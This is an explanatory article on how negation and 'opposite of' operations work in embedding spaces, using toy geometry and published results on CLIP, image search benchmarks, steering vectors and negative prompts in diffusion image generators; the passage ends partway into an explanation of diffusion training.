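# Negation and "Opposite Of" Operations in Image and Language Models: What They Reveal About Representation Geometry

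## What can "not X" and "the opposite of X" mean when concepts are vectors?

Neural networks that process text and images represent their inputs as vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be added, subtracted or flipped in sign. Because words, pictures and ideas all correspond to vectors inside a model, some arithmetic operation might turn the vector for a concept into the vector for its negation. This would be useful to someone who asks an image generator for a street with no cars, or to a developer who wants a chatbot to flatter people less. People use several operations for this purpose, which they describe as negating, subtracting, removing or reversing a concept. These operations differ mathematically and give different results, some of which match neither the absence of the concept nor anything a speaker would call its opposite.

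An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer while processing an input. In real models these vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show most of the difficulties with negation.

### Directions, similarity and distance

Take a toy model that stores four concepts as points in a plane:

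a = (3, 1), b = (3, −1), c = (3, 0), o = (0.5, 0)

If a stands for "hot", b for "cold" and c for "lukewarm", the first coordinate measures roughly how much an item has to do with temperature, and the second measures whether it leans hot or cold. The point o is an outlier with a short vector and little connection to any concept. It could be a rare or garbled string.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the products, so a·b = 3×3 + 1×(−1) = 8. The length of a vector, written |x|, is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is about 3.16 for a and 0.5 for o. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, (x·y)/(|x||y|). It ignores length and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For a and b it is 8/10 = 0.8. Distance is the length of the difference, |x − y|, which is 2 between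 a and b, 1 between a and c, and about 2.69 between a and o. Software that searches for the "nearest" stored item may use any of these three measures, and the choice can change the result when some vectors are much shorter than others.

A concept direction is a direction along which the presence of a concept varies. In the toy space, a − b = (0, 2) points straight up, and up means hotter. In the best-known real example, word embeddings from 2013, king − queen roughly equaled man − woman, so the same step led from masculine words to their feminine counterparts. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) think such findings probably helped popularize the wider idea.

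The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. The strong version applies to every feature a network uses, while the weak version applies to only some.

The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and with seven points on the circle, no day has an exact opposite. Evidence for the weak version varies with the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of the king–queen type but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. A concept can also have a direction without having an opposite. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it steered the model's output towards the bridge. English has no word for what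 the reverse direction would represent, and definitions based on pairs such as male and female do not extend naturally to a feature like this.

### The operations that share the name

In logic, "not a" is the complement of a, meaning everything that is not a. Among the four stored concepts, that is the set b, c and o. In a continuous space, one might fit a linear probe, which is a test of the form w·x > t. Researchers use such probes to measure the value of a concept, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes. If the probe marks one side of a line as hot, the complement is the whole other side. In both cases the complement contains more than one vector, so any procedure that returns a single vector for "not a" has picked one member of the complement, and logic doesn't determine which one.

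Reflection flips a vector x through a reference point r, which is treated as neutral. The result is 2r − x, or −x when r is zero.

Projection removes a vector's component along some direction. Removing the component of x along a gives x − ((x·a)/(a·a)) a. This vector is at right angles to a, so its dot product with a is zero.

Another approach subtracts a difference between two concepts, computing x − k(a − b), where k sets how far to move x. This is the king–queen arithmetic with an adjustable strength. Unlike reflection, it requires b, or a set of examples of b, in advance.

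The remaining option is to train a function f on known pairs of opposites until f("hot") lands near "cold". Training determines what f computes, so it has no formula fixed in advance.

The table applies the operations that have formulas to the four-point example, where d = a − b. The last column gives the nearest stored concept by distance.

| Operation | Formula | Result | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
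| Reflect a through zero | −a | (−3, −1) | o |
| Reflect a through c | 2c − a | (3, −1) | b, exactly |
| Remove a's direction from b | b − ((b·a)/(a·a)) a | (0.6, −1.8) | o |
| Remove the direction d from b | b − ((b·d)/(d·d)) d | (3, 0) | c, exactly |
| Subtract d from a | a − d | (3, −1) | b, exactly |
| Subtract d from a twice | a − 2d | (3, −3) | b, 2 units away |

### The reference point decides the answer

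Reflection through zero sends a to (−3, −1), b to (−3, 1) and c to (−3, 0). The nearest stored concept to each is o, at a distance of about 3.5 or 3.6, and every other stored concept is at least 6 away. So hot, cold and lukewarm all have the same stray item as their "opposite". The meaningful concepts all lie far to the right of zero, so reflection moves them far to the left, where nothing is stored. The closest stored point to that empty side is o, because its vector is short.

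The dot product also ranks o first for −a. Every stored vector has a negative dot product with −a, and the short vector o has the least negative one, at −1.5, compared with −8 for b. Cosine similarity ignores length and ranks b first, with a value of −0.8. That is the right word, but even this best match points almost the opposite way from −a.

Reflecting a through c instead of the origin gives exactly b. Shifting every point three units to the left has the same effect. It puts c at zero, a at (0, 1) and b at (0, −1), so reversing the sign of hot now gives cold. The distances between concepts stay the same, but the cosine between a and b changes from 0.8 to −1 because cosine depends on where the origin is.

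In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) ask which properties of a representation stay the same when it is redescribed, for instance by shifting every vector by the same amount t. Differences between vectors stay the same, because (a + t) − (b + t) = a − b. Cosine similarity between raw vectors is not preserved, though cosine similarity after subtracting the average vector can be. They conclude that "linear representation" refers to several claims that rest on different assumptions, and that researchers often leave these assumptions unstated. For negation, this means that subtracting a difference gives the same result wherever the origin is, but flipping a vector's sign depends on the origin. That origin may have no meaning, and real embeddings are often centred far from it.

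A rough reference point can be good enough. The average of all four stored points, including the outlier, is (2.375, 0), and reflecting a through it gives (1.75, −1), which is nearest to b. But choosing the point well is somewhat circular, because the ideal reference for a is the midpoint between a and its opposite, and anyone who knows that midpoint already knows the opposite. One can approximate the midpoint for "hot" by averaging other temperature words, but it is hard to say what to average for the Golden Gate Bridge.

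Projection has the same dependence. Removing a's direction from b gives (0.6, −1.8), whose length is 1.90, down from 3.16, and the nearest stored concept is again o. This removes most of the first coordinate, which "cold" shares with "hot", and pushes the second further from neutral. Removing the difference direction d instead sends both a and b to lukewarm. Both procedures remove hotness in some sense, but the first mostly removes the topic of temperature, while the second keeps the topic and removes the distinction between hot and cold.

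Learned functions have to solve this problem too. Rimell, Mabona and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Negate Adjectives with Bilinear Models*, trained linear models and neural networks to predict the embedding of an adjective's antonym from the adjective's own embedding. Both kinds of model did better with an extra input that represented the adjective's semantic domain. For "cold", this input could be the average embedding of a group of temperature words, which has the same role as c in the toy space. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, had earlier proposed vectors with separate features for domain and value. Negation would change only the value, so "not blue" would still be a colour. In the toy space, this means flipping the sign of the second coordinate alone, which turns (3, 1) into (3, −1). The proposal was theoretical, and Kruszewski, Paperno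 and colleagues (2017), in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, saw no way to learn such features from text on a large scale.

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, learned a negation step for whole sentences from pairs of a plain sentence and its negated version, with embeddings scaled to lie on a sphere. They rotated each pair so that the plain sentence pointed in one common direction, averaged the steps from there to the negated sentences, and applied the average step to held-out sentences. Across three embedding models and seven languages, the predicted vector had a mean cosine of 0.788 with the embedding of the real negated sentence. Adding "not" therefore moves a sentence's embedding in a fairly regular way, but the score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because a sentence and its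 negation tend to have similar embeddings already.

There is also some evidence that adding "not" changes a sentence embedding differently from substituting an antonym. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) looked for coordinates that shifted consistently in sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model. They used about a thousand pairs in which one sentence gained a "not" ("The project is not successful") and about a thousand in which an antonym replaced a word ("She failed the exam" for "She passed the exam"). Coordinate 544 scored highest for the inserted "not", and coordinate 431 scored highest for the antonyms. This evidence is weak because a direction usually spreads over many coordinates, so the two directions could still overlap substantially.

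### Why "hot" and "cold" sit close together

Hot and cold have a cosine of 0.8 in the toy space, and real word embeddings also place opposites close together. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn vectors from context, on the principle that words with similar surroundings have related meanings, and opposites have very similar surroundings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". The two sentences differ only in the adjective, so a method that uses only the surrounding words will put hot and cold near each other.

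In *Computing Lexical Contrast*, Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) measured how similar the contexts of two words were for 1,358 pairs of strongly contrasting words from the lexical database WordNet. They compared each pair with a synonym pair and a random pair that shared one of its words. The average similarity was 0.064 for contrasting words, 0.056 for synonyms and 0.036 for random pairs, so opposites appeared in slightly *more* similar contexts than synonyms did. The spread within each group was about as large as its average, so the similarity score cannot be used to determine whether a particular pair consists of synonyms or opposites.

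The nature of opposites helps explain this result. Mohammad and colleagues, following the linguist Alan Cruse, note that opposites share many properties and differ saliently along one dimension. A giant and a dwarf are both living beings that eat, walk and think, but they differ in height. Vectors that encode everything about each will therefore be nearly the same. Something that differed from a giant in every respect, such as a tax rate, would not be its opposite. Reversing the sign of the entire vector reverses the shared properties along with the height, which is a large part of why it fails.

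Embeddings of antonyms can be close together and still encode the contrast between them. In the toy space, a and b have a high cosine, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that word2vec, GloVe and especially FastText embeddings contain information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms to some extent. Counter-fitting adjusts trained embeddings to move antonyms apart and synonyms together, but it needs a dictionary of known pairs.

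Opposites also differ in whether they coincide with the complement. A door that is not open is shut, but soup that is not hot may be lukewarm rather than cold. Mohammad and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a third state was possible for each of about 1,500 word pairs, and for most pairs, in every part of speech, the majority said no. Treating "not X" as "the opposite of X" may do little harm for pairs with no third state, but it changes the meaning for the rest.

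### Removing a meaning from a search query

The oldest well-known use of vector negation comes from document search. A conventional search engine handles the query "web NOT internet", which somebody interested in spiders might type, by retrieving documents about webs and then throwing out those that contain the word "internet". Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, proposed to remove the unwanted meaning from the query before searching. The operator is the projection formula:

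A NOT B = A − ((A·B)/(B·B)) B

The new query has a dot product of zero with B. A document whose vector points along B now scores zero, and documents close to B lose most of what B contributed to their score, even if they never contain the negated word. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) gives the example of projecting "music" out of "rock", which leaves the components of the vector unrelated to music. In experiments, Widdows and Peters found that the method cut the occurrence of synonyms and neighbours of the negated term by up to 76% compared with Boolean filtering.

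A word B corresponds to a line, while "NOT B" corresponds to the subspace of all vectors at right angles to B, which has 299 dimensions in a 300-dimensional space. The operator needs a second input, another query A, because only projecting A into that subspace gives a usable vector.

Removing B's whole neighbourhood is the aim in search, but it goes too far as an account of what "not" means in language. Kruszewski and colleagues object that somebody who is Italian but not Roman still shares a great deal with Romans, including a language. The toy example has the same flaw: "cold NOT hot" should equal "cold", since nothing cold is hot, but the projection removes four fifths of the temperature coordinate and returns (0.6, −1.8).

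### What people mean by "not a dog"

Kruszewski and colleagues also argue that the search for a vector version of the complement was misdirected. Logically, "this is not a dog" fits a wolf and a screwdriver equally well, but in conversation it hardly ever suggests a screwdriver. Speakers usually deny something a listener might have believed, so the denial brings to mind a small set of things that could be mistaken for a dog or found in its place. On this view, "not" works as a graded selection of alternatives, and the same similarity between word vectors that makes antonyms hard to separate should predict which alternatives come to mind.

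They tested the idea on 2,649 pairs, made by matching 50 nouns with candidate alternatives from dictionaries, word-association norms, visual similarity ratings and random draws. Crowd workers rated the plausibility of sentences in two frames on a scale from 1 to 5. Sentences in the first frame corrected a mistaken label, as in "this is not a dog, it is a cat". In the second, one thing was missing from a place while another was present. After discarding pairs on which raters disagreed too much, the researchers kept 1,231 pairs in the first frame and 1,203 in the second. On held-out pairs, the mean ratings correlated with the plain cosine between the two nouns' vectors, built from a corpus of 2.8 billion words, at 0.860 for the first frame and 0.893 for the second. The researchers' own ratings of the same pairs correlated with the crowd's at 0.885 and 0.928, so a better model would have had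 little room to improve on cosine.

This procedure predicts alternatives for "not a dog" by ranking the neighbours of the unaltered vector for "dog", without negating any vector. In the toy space, ranking the alternatives to a by distance gives c, then b, then o, whereas reflection through zero put o first. Ranking the lukewarm reading first also agrees with some linguists' view of negated adjectives, that "not hot" usually conveys something between "hot" and "cold".

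The correlations probably overstate how well similarity alone predicts people's ratings. Kruszewski and colleagues dropped pairs of a word with itself ("this is not a cat, it is a cat") because they confused the raters, but cosine would have ranked those pairs highest. The data also contained few synonyms, and they point out that "this is not an automobile, it is a car" should get a low rating from people but a high cosine score. Cosine is also the same whichever word comes first, whereas "there is no cat here, but there is an animal" sounds better than the reverse. The researchers suggest treating negation as a function that takes the negated word and returns a probability for each possible continuation. The probability would be high for similar words but very low for words so similar that they would contradict the denial.

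## Do image–text encoders represent "no"?

Someone who searches a photo library for "a beach with no people" relies on the model to handle the negation. Many such search tools use CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), an OpenAI model that places captions and images in a shared embedding space. CLIP turns the query into a single vector, so the word "no" can affect the search only by changing that vector's direction.

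### How CLIP learns to match captions and images

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Both produce vectors of length 1, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector equals their cosine similarity. A search returns the images with the highest cosine to the query. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with captions. At each training step, CLIP computes the cosine s_jk between every image j and every caption k in a batch of 32,768 pairs. The training loss for image j is

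−log( exp(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk/τ) )

where τ is a scale factor. The loss falls when image j matches its own caption better than it matches the others. A second term does the same for each caption across all the images.

This puts little pressure on CLIP to learn "no". Captions mostly describe what a picture shows, and *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 0.7% of the captions in such training data contain a negation. Even when a caption contains one, CLIP rarely needs it to match the caption to its image. For example, the words "dog" and "grass" are usually enough to pick out "a dog not on the grass" from thousands of unrelated captions. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) points out that the same batch hardly ever contains "a dog on the grass" as well.

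While building training data for *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) ran into a different problem with captions that consist only of a negation. "An image without a turtle" is true of nearly every image in a batch, but the loss treats all but one of them as mismatches.

### NegBench and the affirmation bias

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In the retrieval task, the model is given a caption that mentions something absent and must find the matching image. The usual score is recall@5, the share of queries for which the correct image is among the top five results. In the multiple-choice task, the model receives an image and four captions, and the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image counts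 as its answer. The correct caption may affirm an object, negate one, or do both.

Adding a negation to the queries lowered recall@5 by only 6.8 to 7.7 points for three standard versions of CLIP on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. But on multiple-choice questions made from another collection, VOC2007, CLIP answered correctly 82% of the time when the right answer was an affirmation and only 3% of the time when it was a negation, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

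A score that far below chance means that CLIP consistently makes the same mistake. In one item, the picture shows a motorbike and no person. The correct caption is that there is no person, and one of the wrong captions is that there is no motorbike. An encoder that ignores "not" compares the picture with "person" and with "motorbike", and "motorbike" fits better, so it selects the caption that negates what the picture contains. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias.

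Retrieval tests hide most of the encoders' difficulty with negation. Sammani and colleagues reran NegBench's retrieval queries and had a separate vision-language model check the top result for each. The top image showed the right scene for 47.2% of queries, and it also lacked the negated object for 40.3% of queries. About 85% of the images with the right scene therefore satisfied the negation anyway, probably because most objects are absent from most pictures and the rest of a long caption narrows the search. Multiple-choice tests remove this help because their four captions differ only in what they affirm and negate.

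Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP models with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found that the larger models did no better on the multiple-choice task. LLaVA, a chatbot that combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model, did far better than CLIP. This suggests that the image encoder supplies enough information and that much of the failure comes from how CLIP encodes the text or compares it with the image.

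Better training data helps somewhat. Fine-tuning CLIP on synthetic captions with negation raised its accuracy on COCO multiple choice from 39.2% to 54.4%, while fine-tuning on the original captions of the same images lowered it to 34.7%. The benefit for retrieval was less clear. Recall@5 on negated queries rose from 48.0% to 57.8% with the best set of negated captions, but the original captions alone raised it to 54.5%, so most of the gain did not require negated captions. The remaining errors could mean that CLIP needs still better data, or that a single vector per caption cannot represent negation adequately.

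### The argument that no CLIP-like space can work

Kang and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They imagine ideal encoders that can put each vector anywhere on the unit sphere, and claim that no arrangement can handle both basic categorisation and negation. Write i(x) for the vector of a picture of concept x, t(x) for the vector of its name, and t(¬x) for the vector of "not x". Basic categorisation requires a picture of a cat to match "cat" better than "dog". Negation requires three more things for any two different concepts x and y:

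1. t(x)·t(¬x) < t(y)·t(¬x). "Not cat" is less similar to "cat" than to "dog".
2. i(x)·t(¬x) < i(x)·t(y). A picture of a cat fits "not cat" even worse than it fits "dog".
3. t(x)·t(y) < t(¬x)·t(¬y). "Not cat" and "not dog" are more alike than "cat" and "dog".

The proof, in the paper's supplement, takes M mutually exclusive concepts and spreads their vectors as evenly as possible. Every pair then has the same cosine, −1/(M − 1), and all the vectors add up to zero. With three concepts, the vectors lie in a plane at 120° to each other and each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The proof then looks for the vector t(¬x) with the greatest total similarity to pictures of all the other concepts, minus its similarity to a picture of x. Because the picture vectors sum to zero, this total simplifies:

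t(¬x)·(Σ_v i(v) − 2i(x)) = −2 t(¬x)·i(x)

The unit vector that maximises it is −i(x), the reflection of x through zero, which is a meaningful reference point because it is the average of all the concepts. If names and pictures share the same vectors, the similarity between "not cat" and "not dog" is (−cat)·(−dog), which equals cat·dog because the minus signs cancel. So "not cat" and "not dog" are exactly as alike as "cat" and "dog", and the third condition fails.

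The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the three conditions alone. They only require some similarities to be lower than others, whereas the proof also requires t(¬x) to maximise a particular sum. Other vectors satisfy all three. Let n be a unit vector at right angles to every concept, and set t(¬x) = −0.6x + 0.8n. For three concepts, the cosines are:

| Pair | Reflection, −x | With a shared part, −0.6x + 0.8n |
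|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "dog" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "not cat" and "cat" | −1 | −0.6 |
| "not cat" and "dog" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "not cat" and "not dog" | −0.5 | 0.46 |

Every picture still matches its own name best, and all three negation conditions now hold. The shared component n makes "not cat" and "not dog" similar, while the −0.6x term keeps each away from the concept it negates. The same formula works for any larger number of evenly spread concepts, as long as the space has one spare dimension. The lemma shows that reflection fails the third condition, but it does not rule out every CLIP-like space.

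The third condition is open to dispute. Kang and colleagues defend it by pointing out that, among M concepts, "not x" and "not y" are both true of M − 2, while "x" and "y" are never true of the same one. This is a good argument if "not x" means everything except x. It is weaker if "not a cat" brings to mind a few likely alternatives, as Kruszewski and colleagues found for human readers, because "not a cat" might then suggest a dog and "not a dog" might suggest a cat.

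Image search never compares two captions with each other, so the violated condition would not affect the results. Under reflection, a picture of a cat scores −1 with "not cat" and every other picture scores 1/(M − 1), so a search for "not cat" would correctly rank pictures of cats last.

Reflection has a drawback when a model ranks captions for the same image. With 1,000 concepts, a picture of a dog would have a cosine of only about 0.001 with "not cat", although "not cat" is completely true of it. Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, examined what happens if every true description must score exactly 1 and every false one exactly −1. "A cat or a dog" is true of a picture of a cat and of a picture of a dog, so the embeddings of both pictures must point in the same direction as the caption's. The same argument applies to any two pictures, so all pictures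 would point in the same direction, and no caption could be true of one and false of another. This rules out perfect logical scoring by cosine, but Brody left open whether a system with looser requirements could work.

### A negation direction that image search does not use

The shared component n has a rough counterpart in the real CLIP. Sammani and colleagues had a language model write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions. They then recorded the text encoder's activations at the end-of-text token, where CLIP takes the embedding of the whole caption. In all three CLIP models they tried, a linear classifier trained on part of this data distinguished held-out plain and negated captions with at least 99% accuracy at layer 4. Early and late layers encoded the difference less well.

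Earlier work helps explain why layer 4 does so well. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, ran CLIP on pairs such as "There are no giraffes" and "There are some giraffes". They copied activations from the negated caption's run into the other, one layer and one word position at a time, and measured how much of the difference in image matching each copy restored. Up to layer 3, almost all of the effect came from the position of "no". At layer 4 it moved to the last two positions, and from layer 8 it was mostly in the last one. CLIP therefore carries some information about the negation to the end of the caption.

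Quantmeyer and colleagues obtained these results on examples that CLIP classified correctly. But they also examined the attention heads, which pass information between positions, and found that the heads that respond to "no" behaved the same way whether CLIP chose the right caption or the wrong one. A failure to detect the word therefore doesn't explain the errors well.

A small calculation shows how an encoder can register a negation without any effect on the search. Suppose that the vector for "not x" is 0.8x + 0.6n, and that n is at right angles to every image vector. A classifier that measures the component along n will detect every negated caption. The score with an image i, however, is

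(0.8x + 0.6n)·i = 0.8(x·i)

so the images appear in exactly the same order as they would for "x". The classifier can use any direction in which captions differ, but the search can only use directions in which images differ too. Pictures differ in what they contain, and there is no obvious visual feature that would mark one as "negated".

The real CLIP may not work exactly like this, and it does make some use of negation. It chose the right caption in 68.6% of pairs like the giraffe sentences, where guessing would give 50%. The calculation may still explain why Alhamoud and colleagues saw plain and negated captions overlap when they plotted CLIP's embeddings. Such plots show only the few directions with the most variation, so they can leave out a small, consistent shift. The classifier's result is also limited, because the classifier can tell that a caption contains a negation but wasn't trained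 to identify which object is negated.

To find out whether CLIP could make better use of the signal, Sammani and colleagues used the classifier's direction as a steering vector. With w as the unit vector in that direction, they replaced the activation h at each layer with

(1 − α)h + α|h|w

and got the best results with α = 0.13. Their test, SimpleNeg, has 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier, and a database of 25,000 images. A result counts as correct if a judge model finds the right scene and does not find the negated object. Steering raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%. CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples with negation reached 53.1%.

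Steering's advantage over fine-tuning depends on the judge model. With two smaller judges, the fine-tuned CLIP scored slightly higher than steering, at 55.9% against 53.7% and 55.0% against 54.0%. Steering clearly improved on the original CLIP with all three judges. In a further test of ten queries about unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors, steering raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, which is only two more correct answers.

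It is less clear why steering works. It adds the same vector to every query, so the vector cannot encode which object to leave out, such as a cashier or a fridge. It may strengthen the negation signal early enough for later layers to combine it with the right noun. It may instead favour emptier pictures, which are less likely to contain any given object. Sammani and colleagues found that large values of the steering strength α made the results worse, but they reported no comparison with a random direction and no test to distinguish these two explanations.

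### How ConCLIP sends every negation to one place

Fine-tuning can also move negated captions to a new region where their embeddings barely distinguish one object from another. ConCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on template-based captions with negation. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 plain and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and plotted the embeddings. ConCLIP separated the plain captions from the negated ones, but it placed the negated captions for all the objects close to a single point. A text-only sentence encoder kept both distinctions, with objects varying along one axis of the plot and negation along another.

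ConCLIP keeps the n term of −0.6x + 0.8n and loses the x term. "Not cat" and "not dog" therefore become almost identical, which satisfies the third condition of Kang and colleagues as well as any arrangement could. ConCLIP fails the first two conditions because the vector no longer depends on which concept the caption negates.

ConCLIP performs poorly at search. For "a kitchen with no fridge", it returned pictures of a toilet. On SimpleNeg, its top image was correct for 30.7% of queries, well below the original CLIP's rate, and it got none of the ten unusual scenes right. Yet Xiao and colleagues report that it scores 99.70% on held-out examples from CC-Neg, the dataset used to train it.

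A shortcut could explain both results. If the task is to prefer a true caption to a false one that contains a negation, an encoder can succeed by moving all negated captions away from all images. Consistent with this, Sammani and colleagues observed that ConCLIP gave negated queries lower cosines with images than any plain query. The plots for the original CLIP show no point where negated captions gather, so that point appears to come from the fine-tuning rather than from a meaning of "no" that CLIP had already learned.

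### Repairs that split the caption

Two other repairs leave CLIP's parameters unchanged and treat the negated part of a caption separately. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) represents a negation as a region of the embedding space. A language model splits a caption such as "a photo of a dog but not a cat" into "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP embeds the first as a vector a and the second, the unwanted concept, as a vector n. Each vector is surrounded by a cap, the set of points whose cosine with that vector is at least t. The full caption corresponds to the part of a's cap outside n's cap.

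Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues think a region is necessary because "not a cat" leaves too many possibilities open for one vector to represent. They offer a proof that no single vector can separate pictures of cats from all others by a fixed margin, but it shows only that the dividing score cannot be positive. A negative dividing score works in an idealised space where unrelated concepts are at right angles. There, the reflected vector −cat gives cats a score near −1 and everything else a score near 0, so any value in between separates them.

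SpaceVLM itself ends up with a single vector, which points to the middle of the region. According to its published pseudocode, this is

d = [ sin(α + θ/2) a − sin(α − θ/2) n ] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between a and n, and α is the angle whose cosine is t. If a and n have a cosine of 0.9 and t is 0.93, then d is about 1.30a − 0.34n. In other words, the method subtracts some of the unwanted concept, which here turns the query about 9° away from it. When the caption contains nothing but a negation, the method uses "This is a photo" as the wanted part, so this neutral caption serves as a reference point.

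The results on NegBench's COCO multiple-choice items show how much this helps. All figures are percentage accuracies reported by Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues, and guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Affirmation | Negation | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.0 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
| ConCLIP | 15.6 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's synthetic data | 73.1 | 33.2 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
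| CLIP with SpaceVLM | 77.4 | 71.8 | 50.0 | 66.3 |

The method also raised the average of SigLIP-2, a newer, similar model, from 29.8% to 63.6%. On COCO retrieval, it raised CLIP's recall@5 for negated queries from 47.9% to 55.1%, about the same as for queries without negation. These gains show that CLIP's embedding space is organised well enough to exclude a concept once another system has identified it. They do not show that CLIP's text encoder can interpret "not", because the language model interprets the negation and CLIP receives only two plain captions. Negative prompts in image generators work similarly, because the user types the unwanted concept separately.

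CLIPGlasses, the system that Xiao and colleagues propose, tries to recover the unwanted concept from CLIP's own text encoder. One added module, called Lens, takes the encoder's activations for a caption such as "no dog" and learns to output the vector for "dog". A second module, Frame, looks at the caption and the image together and predicts a strength λ between 0 and 1. The final score is

score = s(image, caption) − λ · max( s(image, negated concept), 0 )

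where s is CLIP's usual similarity, multiplied by a scale factor. A small classifier switches the subtraction off for captions without negation, which largely preserves CLIP's performance on ordinary image classification. The predicted λ also varies sensibly with the wording. It was highest on average for "no" and lowest for "may not be".

CLIPGlasses and ConCLIP were both trained on CC-Neg, where CLIPGlasses scored 96.56% and ConCLIP 99.70%. On NegBench's COCO multiple-choice items, which neither had seen, CLIPGlasses scored 34.51% and ConCLIP 25.70%. CLIPGlasses also needed less data. After training on only 5,000 images from a different dataset, it scored 93.36% on CC-Neg, while ConCLIP's method scored 65.91%.

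The 34.51% is not directly comparable with SpaceVLM's 66.3%, because the two papers seem to score the COCO items differently. NegCLIP, another fine-tuned version of CLIP, gets 10.20% in the CLIPGlasses comparison but 26.8% in the SpaceVLM one. NegBench also reports two different scores for CLIP on COCO, 39% in its main results and 16% in an appendix. Even so, 34.51% is less than ten points above guessing, so Lens and Frame recover only part of the accuracy that reading the caption correctly would give.

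Both methods lower an image's score for resembling something visible. This suits "no dog" or "no fridge", but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to a phrase such as "not authentic", where the picture may contain nothing to subtract.

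## What does a negative prompt compute?

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, almost always draws a mustache when the prompt describes a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache". For such cases, many image generators have a second text box for a negative prompt, where the user types only "a mustache". Neither prompt needs a word for "not", because the negation is a minus sign in the calculation that combines them.

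### Current generators and "no X"

Newer generators still have trouble with negation in an ordinary prompt. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo et al., 2026) tested eleven model configurations on 4,800 prompts, with four images per prompt. It compared matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and counted an image as correct only if it contained the cup. Nine of the eleven configurations scored lower on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colour, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. A model that ignored the colour phrase would probably have done better, since most of the cups it drew would not be red. The word "red" apparently makes a red cup more likely even with "non-" in front of it. The effect depended on what the prompt negated. For "near" and "far from", accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%.

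Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with more than 900,000 images, in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. Each item pairs a prompt that includes something with a prompt that negates it, such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one. Image-recognition models score how clearly the lamp appears in each picture, from 0 to 1, and the difference between the two scores measures sensitivity to the negation. Three models with downloadable weights averaged at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09. Even a perfect generator would have scored below 1, because the recognition models gave an average of only about 0.64 to pictures that were supposed to contain the object, but 0.09 is still a small part of the possible range. The two closed models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

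In over 450,000 evaluations, Gautam and colleagues found practically no cases where the object appeared when the prompt negated it but not when the prompt requested it. This doesn't conflict with the result for red cups, which compares the negated prompt with one that never mentions the object. Guo and Du (2026) note in *VSF* that "a scientist who is not wearing glasses" sometimes produces glasses more often than plain "a scientist".

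A text encoder that handles negation better does not necessarily solve the problem. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained for negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues had more success applying SpaceVLM to GALIP, an older kind of generator, raising accuracy on negated prompts by up to 37%. GALIP receives the whole prompt as one vector, so SpaceVLM can subtract the unwanted concept before generation starts. Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each token, which SpaceVLM does not handle.

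### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a program takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases, so x_t ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. A neural network receives x_t, t and the image's caption c, and learns to predict the noise. We write its prediction as ε(x_t, c).

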